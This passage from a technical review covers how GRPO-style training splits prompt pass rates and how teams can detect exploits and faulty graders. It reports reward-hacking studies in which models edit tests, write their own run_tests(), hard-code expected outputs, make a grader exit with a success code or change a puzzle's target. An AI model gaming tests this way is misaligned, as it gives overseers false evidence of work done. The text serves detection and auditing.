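An update that raises the probability of the sampled correct answers can lower the probability of correct answers that weren't sampled, even while the total probability of a correct answer grows. Plyusov and colleagues simulated one prompt with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The pass rate rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes the model concentrated its probability on a small fraction of the correct answers.

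This narrowing can push pass rates toward zero on other prompts where only the abandoned approach works, though not on the prompt itself. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a small model on mazes where the verifier accepts only one exact sequence of moves, so no maze had alternative correct answers to lose. During GRPO training, the share of held-out mazes that the model could solve at least once in many attempts often dropped early and later recovered.

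The final maze results are also strong evidence of endpoint peaks without cheating. The model trained with GRPO in groups of 16 solved 73.9% of mazes on a single attempt and 74.2% within 256 attempts. On a maze with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.9, the model would fail at least a tenth of single attempts but would almost certainly succeed within 256. The two averages are so close that at most about 4% of the mazes can have pass rates in that range. The model almost always solved nearly three quarters of the mazes and almost never solved the rest. An exploit can't explain the upper peak, because only the correct path was rewarded.

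The pattern for language models is similar to the one in the formula. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, G = 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

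Training with groups of eight more than tripled the model's single-attempt success rate, but it also increased the number of problems the model failed on all 256 attempts. The formula doesn't predict that eight is the worst group size, since r differs between prompts and changes during training.

Plyusov and colleagues' F-GRPO multiplies each group's advantages by (1 − k/G)^γ, where k of the group's G answers are correct and γ is usually 0.5. This weakens updates from groups that are mostly correct. With groups of eight, it raised success within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. Most of that gain may come from smaller updates in general, because ordinary GRPO with a learning rate lowered to match reached 69.2%.

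### How the training objective changes the split

Methods that put more weight on hard prompts can prevent much of the split. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces one called MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (mean of the group's rewards)

In the hiking problem, with two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer gets +3 and each wrong one −1. GRPO gives them +1.73 and −0.58.

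The formula comes from a different objective, maximum likelihood. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average of p, so an increase of 0.01 counts equally at any pass rate. Maximum likelihood maximizes the average of ln(p), whose slope is 1/p, so the same small increase counts a hundred times as much at a pass rate of 0.01 as at 1. MaxRL approximates this objective more closely as the group size grows. With 128 answers per prompt, it weights a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 by about 72 and a prompt at 0.99 by about 1, while GRPO weights both by about 10.

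The same difference appears in the multiplier that scales each update, which is σ for GRPO and σ² for Dr. GRPO. For MaxRL, the multiplier is 1 − k/G, the share of wrong answers, when at least one answer is right.

| Method | 1 of 8 right | 4 of 8 right | 7 of 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GRPO | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| MaxRL | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

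GRPO and Dr. GRPO apply the same multiplier to a prompt with one success in eight as to a prompt with seven. MaxRL's multiplier is seven times as large for the harder prompt. But under MaxRL, as under the other methods, a group whose answers are all wrong provides no learning signal.

In the example with strategies A and B, changing the objective changes where the pass rates end up. Strategy A gains weight as long as 0.7 times the weight on its prompts exceeds 0.3 times the weight on B's. Under GRPO, the two kinds of prompt always have equal weights, because their pass rates add up to 1. A therefore keeps growing, and the pass rates go to 1 and 0. Under maximum likelihood, the weights are 1/p, so the two sides balance when

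0.7 / (pass rate on A's prompts) = 0.3 / (pass rate on B's prompts)

This happens at pass rates of 0.7 and 0.3. MaxRL with groups of eight settles at nearly the same rates, 0.72 and 0.28. The same prompts and strategies produce peaks at the ends of the pass-rate range under GRPO but not under MaxRL.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares real runs in the pass-rate histograms mentioned earlier. They show SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a 360-million-parameter model, every ten epochs over 50 epochs of training on GSM8K. The third method, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. According to Bay and Yearick, its advantages are the same as Dr. GRPO's apart from a constant factor.

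All three runs started from the same distribution of pass rates. GRPO and RLOO gradually moved prompts into the histogram bars for no correct answers and all correct answers, and emptied the bars in between. MaxRL moved prompts toward higher pass rates but kept them spread over the whole range. The middle bars have unequal widths, which affects their appearance but not the growth of the two end bars.

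Results on test problems point the same way:

| Method | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 16 | Within 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.3% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| RLOO | 27.5% | 38.8% | 48.5% |
| MaxRL | 33.2% | 60.3% | 83.4% |

After GRPO, the model failed to solve about half of the test problems in 1,024 attempts at each, compared with about a sixth after MaxRL. The runs used the same starting model, training problems and number of answers per prompt, so the difference comes from the advantage formula, not from uneven difficulty or small groups. The effect may be larger or smaller in other runs, because this model was very small and trained on the same problems 50 times.

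The effect was milder in a larger model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also sampled 4,096 answers to each of 30 AIME problems from Qwen3-4B-Base before and after training. The starting model solved 23 problems at least once. The GRPO-trained model also solved 23, but gained one problem and lost another. The MaxRL-trained model solved 27, including every problem either of the others solved.

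In the A and B example, MaxRL protects B's prompts, but its mean accuracy settles at 0.58, while GRPO's approaches 0.70. In the GSM8K runs, though, MaxRL had the highest accuracy both on a single attempt and on many. This is further evidence that strategies aren't fully exclusive in practice, since exclusive strategies would force a trade-off between single-attempt and many-attempt accuracy.

The expected distribution of pass rates therefore depends on the training objective. Growth at both ends is ordinary with GRPO and many passes through the same prompts, but it would be surprising with MaxRL and worth investigating.

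### Tracking the two peaks separately

Many training logs record only one of the peaks, or the sum of both. *DAPO*'s log of prompts with 32 correct answers out of 32 covers only the upper peak. Bay and Yearick fitted it with the average of p³² over prompts, which hardly changes when a prompt's pass rate falls from 0.5 to 0. The log would therefore look almost the same whether the remaining prompts were improving slowly or getting worse.

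The share of silent groups has the opposite problem, because it combines both peaks. In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a Stanford student project, Gupta trained a 500-million-parameter model on number puzzles for 100 steps, with groups of eight. The share of silent groups stayed at about 28% throughout. At the start, nearly all of these groups contained only wrong answers in the correct format (27% of all groups). By the end, most contained only correct answers (24% of all groups). The rewards weren't strictly binary, since a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1, but the same change could happen with 0/1 rewards. Separate counts of all-wrong and all-right groups would have shown the change, but the silent share alone would not.

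## What do exploits and faulty graders do to the split?

An exploit earns the same reward of 1 as a correct answer, so exploits can't form a separate cluster of pass rates. They can only raise the pass rates of the prompts on which they work. Grader faults also raise or lower pass rates, even if the model never learns to exploit them.

### An exploit that works on every prompt

In the earlier example of shared strategies, strategy A solves 70% of the prompts and strategy B solves the other 30%. Now add an exploit that earns reward 1 on every prompt. It starts with a weight of 0.001, and A and B share the rest equally. By the same growth rule as before, the three weights at training time t, before rescaling, are

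- 0.4995 × e^(0.7t) for A
- 0.4995 × e^(0.3t) for B
- 0.001 × e^t for the exploit

| Training time | Exploit's weight | Pass rate on A's prompts | Pass rate on B's prompts | Average reward | Share of answers that are correct | Silent groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 70% |
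| 30 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 89% |

Until about time 10, the run looks much like the one without an exploit, with B's prompts falling towards zero. The peak near zero then empties as B's prompts cross the middle of the range and join A's near one. Groups in which all eight answers fail drop from 19% of the total at time 10 to less than 1% at time 20. The run ends with a single peak and almost all groups silent, while the share of correct answers has fallen from 67% to 4%. An alarm that looked for two peaks in the pass rates would stop just as the exploit took over.

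A real skill can also empty the lower peak, so an empty lower peak doesn't prove cheating. A strategy's growth depends only on its rewards. If the new strategy solved every prompt correctly, every column would be the same except the share of correct answers, which would equal the average reward. The earlier simulation of 6,000 prompts contained no exploit, and it also ended with nearly all pass rates near one.

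Lowering the exploit's starting weight a hundredfold delays it only modestly. With a starting weight of 0.001, it overtakes A at about time 21, and with a weight of 0.00001, at about time 36. In real training the delay could be longer, because the model can't reinforce an exploit until it samples one.

An exploit that works on only some prompts may become more common and then fade without taking over, like the 75% strategy described earlier. Experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers fit this account. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on arithmetic tasks with verifiers that accepted wrong answers if they contained a trigger. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), when the trigger was the word "python", 0.6% of answers were correct at the end of training, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. When a trigger worked only half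 the time, the model didn't exploit it.

### Why exploits gather on hard prompts

A model can also use an exploit on some prompts and honest methods on others. It gains most from the exploit where its honest answers usually fail. At a pass rate of 0.02, an exploit will probably be the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO will reinforce it strongly, whereas at 0.95 it earns barely more than an honest attempt. Exploits should therefore tend to move prompts out of the lower peak.

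Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found such a pattern in the inductive reasoning task mentioned earlier, where models list each example's label instead of giving a general rule. They detected these shortcuts by renaming the objects in each problem, which leaves a real rule valid but breaks a list of labels. Across all the models they tested, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. These counts come from finished models, so they don't show how any prompt's pass rate changed during training.

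Programming experiments show the effect during training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models with GRPO on 1,461 hard problems. The prompts described three ways to trick the grader, such as making it exit with a success code before it recorded any failures. For all four models, the average pass rate rose under this grader but stayed near zero under a stricter one that blocked the tricks, so nearly every prompt had a true success rate near zero. The faulty grader therefore moved some prompts out of the lower peak, where accurate grading would have kept them.

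Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a simpler test in *Countdown-Code*. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution file and the file that checks the solution. Training rewards the model for passing this check, even if the model has edited it, and adds a small reward for correct formatting. A separate check, which training doesn't use, tests whether the model solved the original puzzle.

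Only two of the eight models Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Two of these fine-tuned models cheated on most problems during reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. The table gives final hacking rates for one model from each kind of training.

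| Model | Training | Hacking rate, most likely tokens | Hacking rate, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | reinforcement learning only | 60.7% | 60.0% |

Every hack passes by definition, so the 7B model's average pass rate on sampled answers must be at least 85%. But a hacking rate of 60% could mean that the 3B model cheats on every puzzle 60% of the time, or that it always cheats on 60% of the puzzles. *Countdown-Code* reports only averages, which are consistent with both. One published answer from the 3B model suggests that difficulty affects whether it cheats. Asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it tried several expressions, failed, and changed the target to 175, a number it could reach.

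### When does hacking take over?

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest published set of runs on this question. It trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B in 325 runs on LeetCode programming problems, which produced more than 19 million answers. In 305 runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would evaluate the solution. The model could write its own run_tests(), and the grader would accept a pass from it. In the other 20 runs, the grader accepted any code that passed the examples shown in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their outputs.

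The rewards weren't strictly binary, because an answer earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the weak check. But if every answer in a group compiles, GRPO gives the same advantages as it would for rewards of 0 and 1.

Deng and colleagues labelled each answer as correct, hacking or other. In the run_tests() experiments, "hacking" includes successful exploits, failed attempts, and working solutions that came with a rigged test function. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were labelled hacking.

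A model that hacked more often before training didn't always reach onset sooner. Onset depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt, and it varied even between runs with identical settings. To predict onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that stores three probabilities for each prompt, one per label. At each step, the simulator draws a group of answers from these probabilities, computes their relative rewards and adjusts the probabilities for every prompt. It learns the size of the adjustments from earlier runs.

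They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the median onset for eight training setups with the larger one. The average error was 11.3%. Predicting the median of five real runs from five others of the same setup gave an error of 23.5%, so chance has a large effect on onset. The 11.3% slightly understates the simulator's error because it includes one setup where both methods have an error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset and Deng and colleagues recorded the final step for each. Without that setup, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

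More answers per prompt led to earlier onset, which makes sense if the model must first sample the exploit by chance. With 16 prompts per step and 16 answers to each, an exploit with a probability of 0.001 per answer appears in about 23% of steps. With 64 answers to each, it appears in about 64%. However, the larger setting also generates four times as many answers per step, so onset after fewer steps doesn't necessarily mean onset after fewer answers.

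Training on easy prompts first also tended to make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard prompts are then grouped at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks. They used the simulator to help choose four prompt orders, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

Deng and colleagues recorded the labels for each prompt at every step, so these runs could show what hacking does to the split. In the run_tests() experiments, they also sampled 1,024 answers per prompt before training. But *SimHack* and its appendix contain no histogram of pass rates or hacking rates by prompt. At onset, every prompt might have a hacking rate of about 50%, or half the prompts might have rates near one. The data, which Deng and colleagues plan to release, could distinguish these cases.

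They do publish a ranking of prompts by how strongly hacking on one prompt spreads to others. The top-ranked prompt is a grid-colouring problem for which the model hard-coded the answers to three grid sizes and returned 0 for all the rest. The spread between prompts supports the idea that an exploit can act as a shared strategy. A behaviour's frequency before training poorly predicted whether it would spread. In the experiments with visible examples, ordinary buggy code that happened to pass the examples was much more common than hard-coding at first, but hard-coding came to dominate.

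### Wrong answers that pass by accident

A wrong answer can also pass without an exploit when the tests are too weak to catch an ordinary mistake. Among published work, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to reporting data on individual groups. Zhang trained three small models on 250 Python tasks using GRPO with groups of eight answers. One set of runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used a different set of about a hundred per task.

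Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each task to find where the original tests passed wrong code. For the main model, this happened on 77 tasks. During training, 45.9% of rewarded answers to those tasks failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Some of these failures were due to flaws in the larger set. Zhang audited all 2,821 of the main model's rewarded answers that failed it and confirmed that 48% contained wrong code.

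The tasks whose tests most often accepted wrong answers weren't all in the peak near a pass rate of one. On tasks where every passing answer in the initial sample had failed the larger test set, 76.8% of groups contained both passes and failures. A single prompt with a pass rate of about 0.17 or 0.83 would produce that share of mixed groups. Checking only prompts with perfect scores for bad grading would therefore have missed most of these groups.

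In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model, every pass was false, so training on those groups reinforced only answers that failed the larger test set. Yet the models didn't learn to produce more false passes. In the main model's runs, false passes made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but accuracy on held-out tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the larger test set.

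These false passes were present from the first step, and the untrained models made the same mistakes. Pass rates measured before training would already include them, so comparing later rates with those wouldn't reveal the problem. The result covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over 400 steps, and larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

### What grading errors do to a pass rate

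For a single prompt, let c be the probability that an answer is correct, a the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. The pass rate is then

p = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + (1 − a − b) × c

Some faults hold a prompt's pass rate near zero or one. If the reference answer is wrong, b is about 1 and a is close to 0, so the pass rate stays near zero however well the model does, unless it makes the same mistake as the reference. If the checker accepts every answer, the pass rate is one. In both cases, the groups provide no training signal.

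Random errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a test program times out unpredictably and rejects 10% of correct answers. A prompt that the model always solves then has a pass rate of 0.9, and only 43% of its groups of eight are silent. The table gives the formula's results for the error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500, assuming the errors are random and equally common on every prompt.

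| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Pass rate if the model is always wrong | Pass rate if the model is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.34 | 0.84 |

Under this assumption, the judge's errors would keep every measured pass rate away from zero and one. In practice, errors depend on the prompt and the answer, so they compress the range less. For example, a judge may accept nearly all wrong answers of one kind and hardly any of another.

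Random errors can also damage training more than errors shared by a whole group. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups left the best validation score within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Silent groups may partly explain the difference. If a trainer flips every reward in a silent group, the group stays silent. But if each reward has a 10% chance of flipping, 57% of silent groups of eight become mixed, and GRPO then learns from false contrasts.

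### How common are these faults?

Wrong references are common enough to matter in some datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite faulty reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. A small lower peak limits how many problems can have wrong references that the model never matches. In Big-Math, the model failed all 64 attempts on only 4.0% of problems, so such references can affect at most 4.0% of the dataset.

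Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested four checker configurations on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

The differences were much smaller on answers that a model wrote. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) scored about 200,000 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B with four verifier configurations, from exact text matching to a version that recognizes equivalent fractions and percentages. The strictest accepted 24.7% of answers and the most lenient 26.3%. Switching between configurations changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

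Format errors widen the split if they fall mainly on hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If it accepted no wrong answers, it would lower the pass rate from 30% to 15% on a hard prompt, but only from 90% to 89% on an easy one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based verifiers reject more correct answers as models get stronger, whereas language-model verifiers are easier to exploit.

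Xin also found that when a verifier misjudges one answer in a prompt's group of eight, it is more likely to misjudge the others, with a correlation of 0.53. Between 65% and 67% of groups were silent, compared with the 9% to 10% expected if every prompt had the same pass rate. Xin doesn't attribute the gap to verifier errors alone, because differences in difficulty between prompts would also produce one, and could even explain all of it. With a perfect verifier and pass rates that follow a Beta(0.15, 0.42) distribution, 65% of groups of eight would be silent and the average pass rate would be 0.26, as Xin observed with the most lenient checker.

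### Tasks with no honest solution

A reward of 1 can come from an honest solution or an exploit, so some researchers use tasks on which an honest answer can't earn it. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so an honest model should have a pass rate of zero on every task, and any pass is a sign of cheating.

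GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software projects, when one test had a wrong expected result, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of tasks with one wrong test. Models could submit up to ten times per task and see which tests had failed. Some edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it.

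On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. A few sentences in the prompt could therefore move the same tasks from near one end of the pass-rate range to near the other. These figures are averages over tasks, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would cheat on the same tasks each time.

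A few of the altered tasks may have been solvable. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the original solution and an empty one failed the new tests, and removed the tasks where either one passed (8.8% of single-test changes and 3.4% of contradictory pairs). They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

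## How can an unexpected split be told from an expected one?

A split is unexpected only if it differs from what the same prompts and model would produce if nothing were wrong. A team can make much of this comparison from its own log if the log keeps each group's rewards together. For the rest, someone has to regrade or read the answers.

### What to record

For every group, the team needs the prompt's identifier, the model checkpoint (the saved version that generated the answers), the group size G and the number of successes k. Four more fields are easy to record and help trace faults later: the grader version, the harness (the code that runs an answer against its tests), the sampling settings and the number of answers that hit the token limit. The team should also save the answers, or a random sample of them, because it can't regrade them from the success counts alone.

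The team needs to log these counts before dynamic sampling removes the silent groups, because the remaining fractions are biased towards the middle. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives the distribution after filtering. For a prompt with pass rate p, the probability of each mixed count is its binomial probability divided by 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. A team with only filtered counts could fit a curve to them, but it would be extrapolating the heights of the two end bars, which are the heights it needs to check.

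### The histogram to expect

The beta-binomial formula from earlier, with n set to the group size G, gives P(k), the expected share of prompts with k successes. To fit it, the team takes one group per prompt from a single checkpoint and chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, which means maximizing the sum of ln P(k) over prompts. A quick approximation needs only the mean m and the variance V of the observed pass fractions:

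ρ = (G × V / (m(1 − m)) − 1) / (G − 1)

α + β = 1/ρ − 1, and α = m × (α + β)

Here ρ is the share of the pooled variance that comes from differences between prompts. Suppose that 1,000 prompts with groups of eight have a mean pass fraction of 0.4 and a variance of 0.15. Then ρ is 0.57, α is 0.30 and β is 0.45. The fitted curve predicts this histogram:

| Successes in 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
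|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prompts | 332 | 107 | 76 | 64 | 59 | 59 | 64 | 79 | 160 |

Two tall end bars are therefore the expected result for this model and these prompts. Comparing the table with the actual counts is a weak test, though, because the same counts determined α and β. Predicting the end bars at a different group size is harder. For a single Beta curve, Tironi and colleagues give both as products:

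share all correct = product of (α + i)/(α + β + i) for i from 0 to G − 1

share all wrong = product of (β + i)/(α + β + i) for i from 0 to G − 1

With groups of 16, the example should have about 270 all-wrong prompts and 118 all-correct ones. Chance alone would usually shift these counts by no more than about 28 and 20, respectively, and uncertainty in α and β widens the range. The uncertainty depends heavily on the number of prompts. In Tironi and colleagues' tests with five attempts per task, the 95% intervals for success over 60 attempts were 25 to 30 percentage points wide with 30 tasks, but under 3 points wide on average in an example with 3,600.

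Results for a smaller group can be predicted from a larger one without fitting a curve. If a prompt has k successes in 16 answers, the chance that eight of those answers, drawn at random, are all wrong is (16 − k choose 8)/(16 choose 8). This chance is 50% for one success and 23% for two. Averaging it over prompts gives the expected share of all-wrong groups of eight.

Low values of α and β are normal. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted Beta-binomials to 16 models' results on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem, and found both parameters far below 1 for every model. Differences between problems typically accounted for about three quarters of the variance, which implies α + β was about 0.3.

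A poor fit doesn't prove a fault either. The Beta curve fitted to the endpoints of Big-Math underestimated Bay and Yearick's share of silent groups of eight by seven percentage points, even though no training was involved. If a single curve fits badly at the first checkpoint, the team can try a mixture of Betas, which took Tironi and colleagues at most 1.4 seconds per dataset. A misfit deserves more attention if it first appears at a later checkpoint where the earlier description should still work.

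### Two groups from the same checkpoint

All these predictions assume that the answers to a prompt are independent once its pass rate is fixed. Testing this assumption requires a second group per prompt from the same checkpoint, because eight matching rewards in one group could come from an easy prompt or from a fault that affected all eight answers.

If the answers are independent, the chance that one group of eight fails completely and the other passes completely is

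2 × p^8 × (1 − p)^8

This probability is largest at a pass rate of 0.5, where it is 2/65,536, or about 3 in 100,000. So 10,000 prompts should yield at most 0.3 such pairs on average, whatever their pass rates. For the example curve above, the expected number is only about 0.05, since few of its prompts have pass rates near 0.5. A single opposite pair could still be chance, because at the maximum rate about a quarter of tests would have at least one. Fewer than one test in 200 would have three or more. With groups of four, chance alone could produce up to 78 opposite pairs on average, so the test is far less useful.

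It also requires fewer than twice as many answers. An opposite pair must start with a silent group, so the team needs a second group only for prompts whose first group was silent.

Opposite pairs reveal only extreme faults. A more sensitive test uses a second group for every prompt. If the two groups of eight have k₁ and k₂ successes and s = k₁ + k₂, then under independence the expected value of (k₁ − k₂)² given s is s(16 − s)/15. The team sums the observed values of (k₁ − k₂)² over all prompts and divides by the sum of the expected values. A ratio clearly above 1 means that the groups differ more than expected from independent sampling at a fixed pass rate (overdispersion).

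An excess has several possible causes, and most are engineering faults.

- **The answers share some state.** If a faulty server reuses one random seed within a group, the group contains eight copies of a single answer and is always silent. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 then gives opposite groups half the time. Shared files can also link answers. Hu and colleagues describe a configuration file that makes a testing tool report failures as passes. If one answer left such a file in a folder that the next answers' tests also used, they could all pass.
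- **The grader fails by batch.** Suppose a crash gives every answer in 1% of groups a reward of 0. Among 1,000 prompts that the model always solves, about 20 would then have one group at 0 of 8 and the other at 8 of 8.
- **The sampling settings differ.** One server may use a shorter token limit or an old copy of the model. Yang found that the limit can reverse a comparison between models. On two sets of programming tasks, two models trained with reinforcement learning beat their starting model on single attempts with about 8,000 tokens, but with about 2,000 tokens both did worse than it.

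To separate these causes, the team can regrade both saved groups with one grader, running each answer in a clean folder. If the disagreement disappears, the grading caused it. If it remains, the team can look for duplicate answers and compare the two groups' lengths, settings and model versions.

A normal result here doesn't show whether the model is using an exploit. If each answer to a prompt independently has a 60% chance of cheating, and only the cheating answers pass, pass rates vary between groups exactly as they would for an honest pass rate of 0.6.

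### When prompts jump

Pass rates should change during training, so comparing checkpoints requires a way to pick out unusual changes, which is difficult with small groups. With groups of eight, the largest possible jump is from 0 of 8 to 8 of 8. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 1 in 12,870 that randomly shuffling the 16 rewards would produce this split.

That looks convincing for one prompt, but a run may have 10,000. Holm's method, a standard correction, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With 10,000 prompts, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.000005. To meet that threshold with groups of 16, a prompt that started at 0 of 16 would have to reach at least 13 of 16. With groups of eight, no result can pass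 if there are more than 643 prompts.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the prompts it flags, and at a 5% limit it would flag jumps from 0 of 8 to 8 of 8 if there were at least 16 of them. A better use of compute is to pick prompts with large jumps from the training log and retest them. With 50 such prompts, for example, the team samples 64 new answers to each prompt from each checkpoint and corrects for 50 tests instead of 10,000. New answers also remove a selection effect, since prompts chosen because their first group of answers was unlucky tend to do better the next time even if the model hasn't changed.

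Yang's results show why these precautions matter. Yang tested nine public models at token limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000, and several seemed to fall behind their starting models when both had many attempts. Only one model met the test for an early gain followed by a later loss, and it did so narrowly. None met it after Holm's correction. For one of the nine, a loss that had looked significant on its own did not recur on 500 new prompts.

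When pass rates on many hard prompts jump within a few steps, the cause may be an exploit, a new skill (as in the earlier model of strategies that prompts share), the model learning the required answer format, or a higher token limit. To separate these explanations, the team regrades answers from before and after the jump with a stricter grader. A real skill raises the pass rate under both graders, whereas the tricks in Hu and colleagues' experiments raised it only under the faulty one. Fifty prompts that jump within the same few steps may all reflect one change in the model, so the team should treat them as one event rather than fifty independent pieces of evidence.

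If a prompt that the model used to fail now has a higher pass rate than prompts that were once easier, this reversal of the difficulty order might be due to an exploit. But noise also produces many such reversals. For two prompts with pass rates of 0.4 and 0.6, groups of eight samples show the wrong order about 14% of the time and a tie equally often.

Yang tests for real reversals and other uneven changes with a single statistic, which avoids thousands of separate tests. The method fits an increasing curve that predicts each prompt's later pass rate from its earlier one. It then splits each prompt's answers into two halves, measures how far the prompt departs from the curve in each half, and multiplies the two departures. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so the products average close to zero if the departures are only noise. Smoothing in the curve adds a small bias,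 which Yang estimates by simulation. In a comparison of ProRL-1.5B with its starting model, the departures in the two halves had a correlation of 0.89, and 38% of prompts fell outside a range that should have held 95% of them.

All 20 of Yang's comparisons failed this test, including those for models trained on worked solutions without any reinforcement learning, so uneven change is ordinary. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* includes a tool that checks whether training preserved the difficulty order, but for the same reason, a failed check isn't a sign of cheating. Repeating the calculation with rewards from a stricter checker is more informative. If most of the reversals disappear, the original grader produced them.

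The size of a jump in pass rate also helps tell the two apart. Yang examined 27 competition problems that the starting model had solved exactly once in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL never solved 44% of them, and its success rate on the others was typically seven times as high, or about 5%. A large set of hard prompts going straight from near zero to near one would be a much bigger change, although repeated training on the same prompts can also produce big legitimate gains.

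**Jumps confined to one grader or harness.** If only prompts that share a test harness improve, the model may have found a weakness in the harness. The prompts may also all cover one topic that the model has just learned, or an engineer may have updated the harness. To check for an update, the team can regrade the earlier checkpoint's answers with the current version. If answers that used to fail now pass, the grader has changed and the model may not have. To tell a newly learned topic from a weakness in the harness, the team can move a sample of the tasks to another harness, or compare them with tasks on a different harness that cover the same topic and had similar earlier pass rates.

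A shuffling test shows whether the jumps are more concentrated in one harness than chance would produce. If 200 of 10,000 prompts jumped and one harness handles 10% of all prompts, it would have about 20 of the jumps by chance. The team shuffles the harness labels many times among prompts with similar starting pass rates and counts how often that harness gets at least as many jumps as it had in the log. Each harness needs its own test, so with five harnesses the smallest p-value must be at most 0.01 under Holm's method.

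### Regrading a sample

Pass counts can help a team decide which answers to audit, but finding out what earned the reward requires examining the answers themselves. The peak near one is the natural place to start. If the team draws 59 answers at random from all-correct groups and a stricter checker finds nothing wrong with any of them, the team can rule out an exploit share above 5% with 95% confidence, because the chance of drawing 59 clean answers at a 5% share is 0.95^59, or 4.8%.

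| Exploit share to rule out | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

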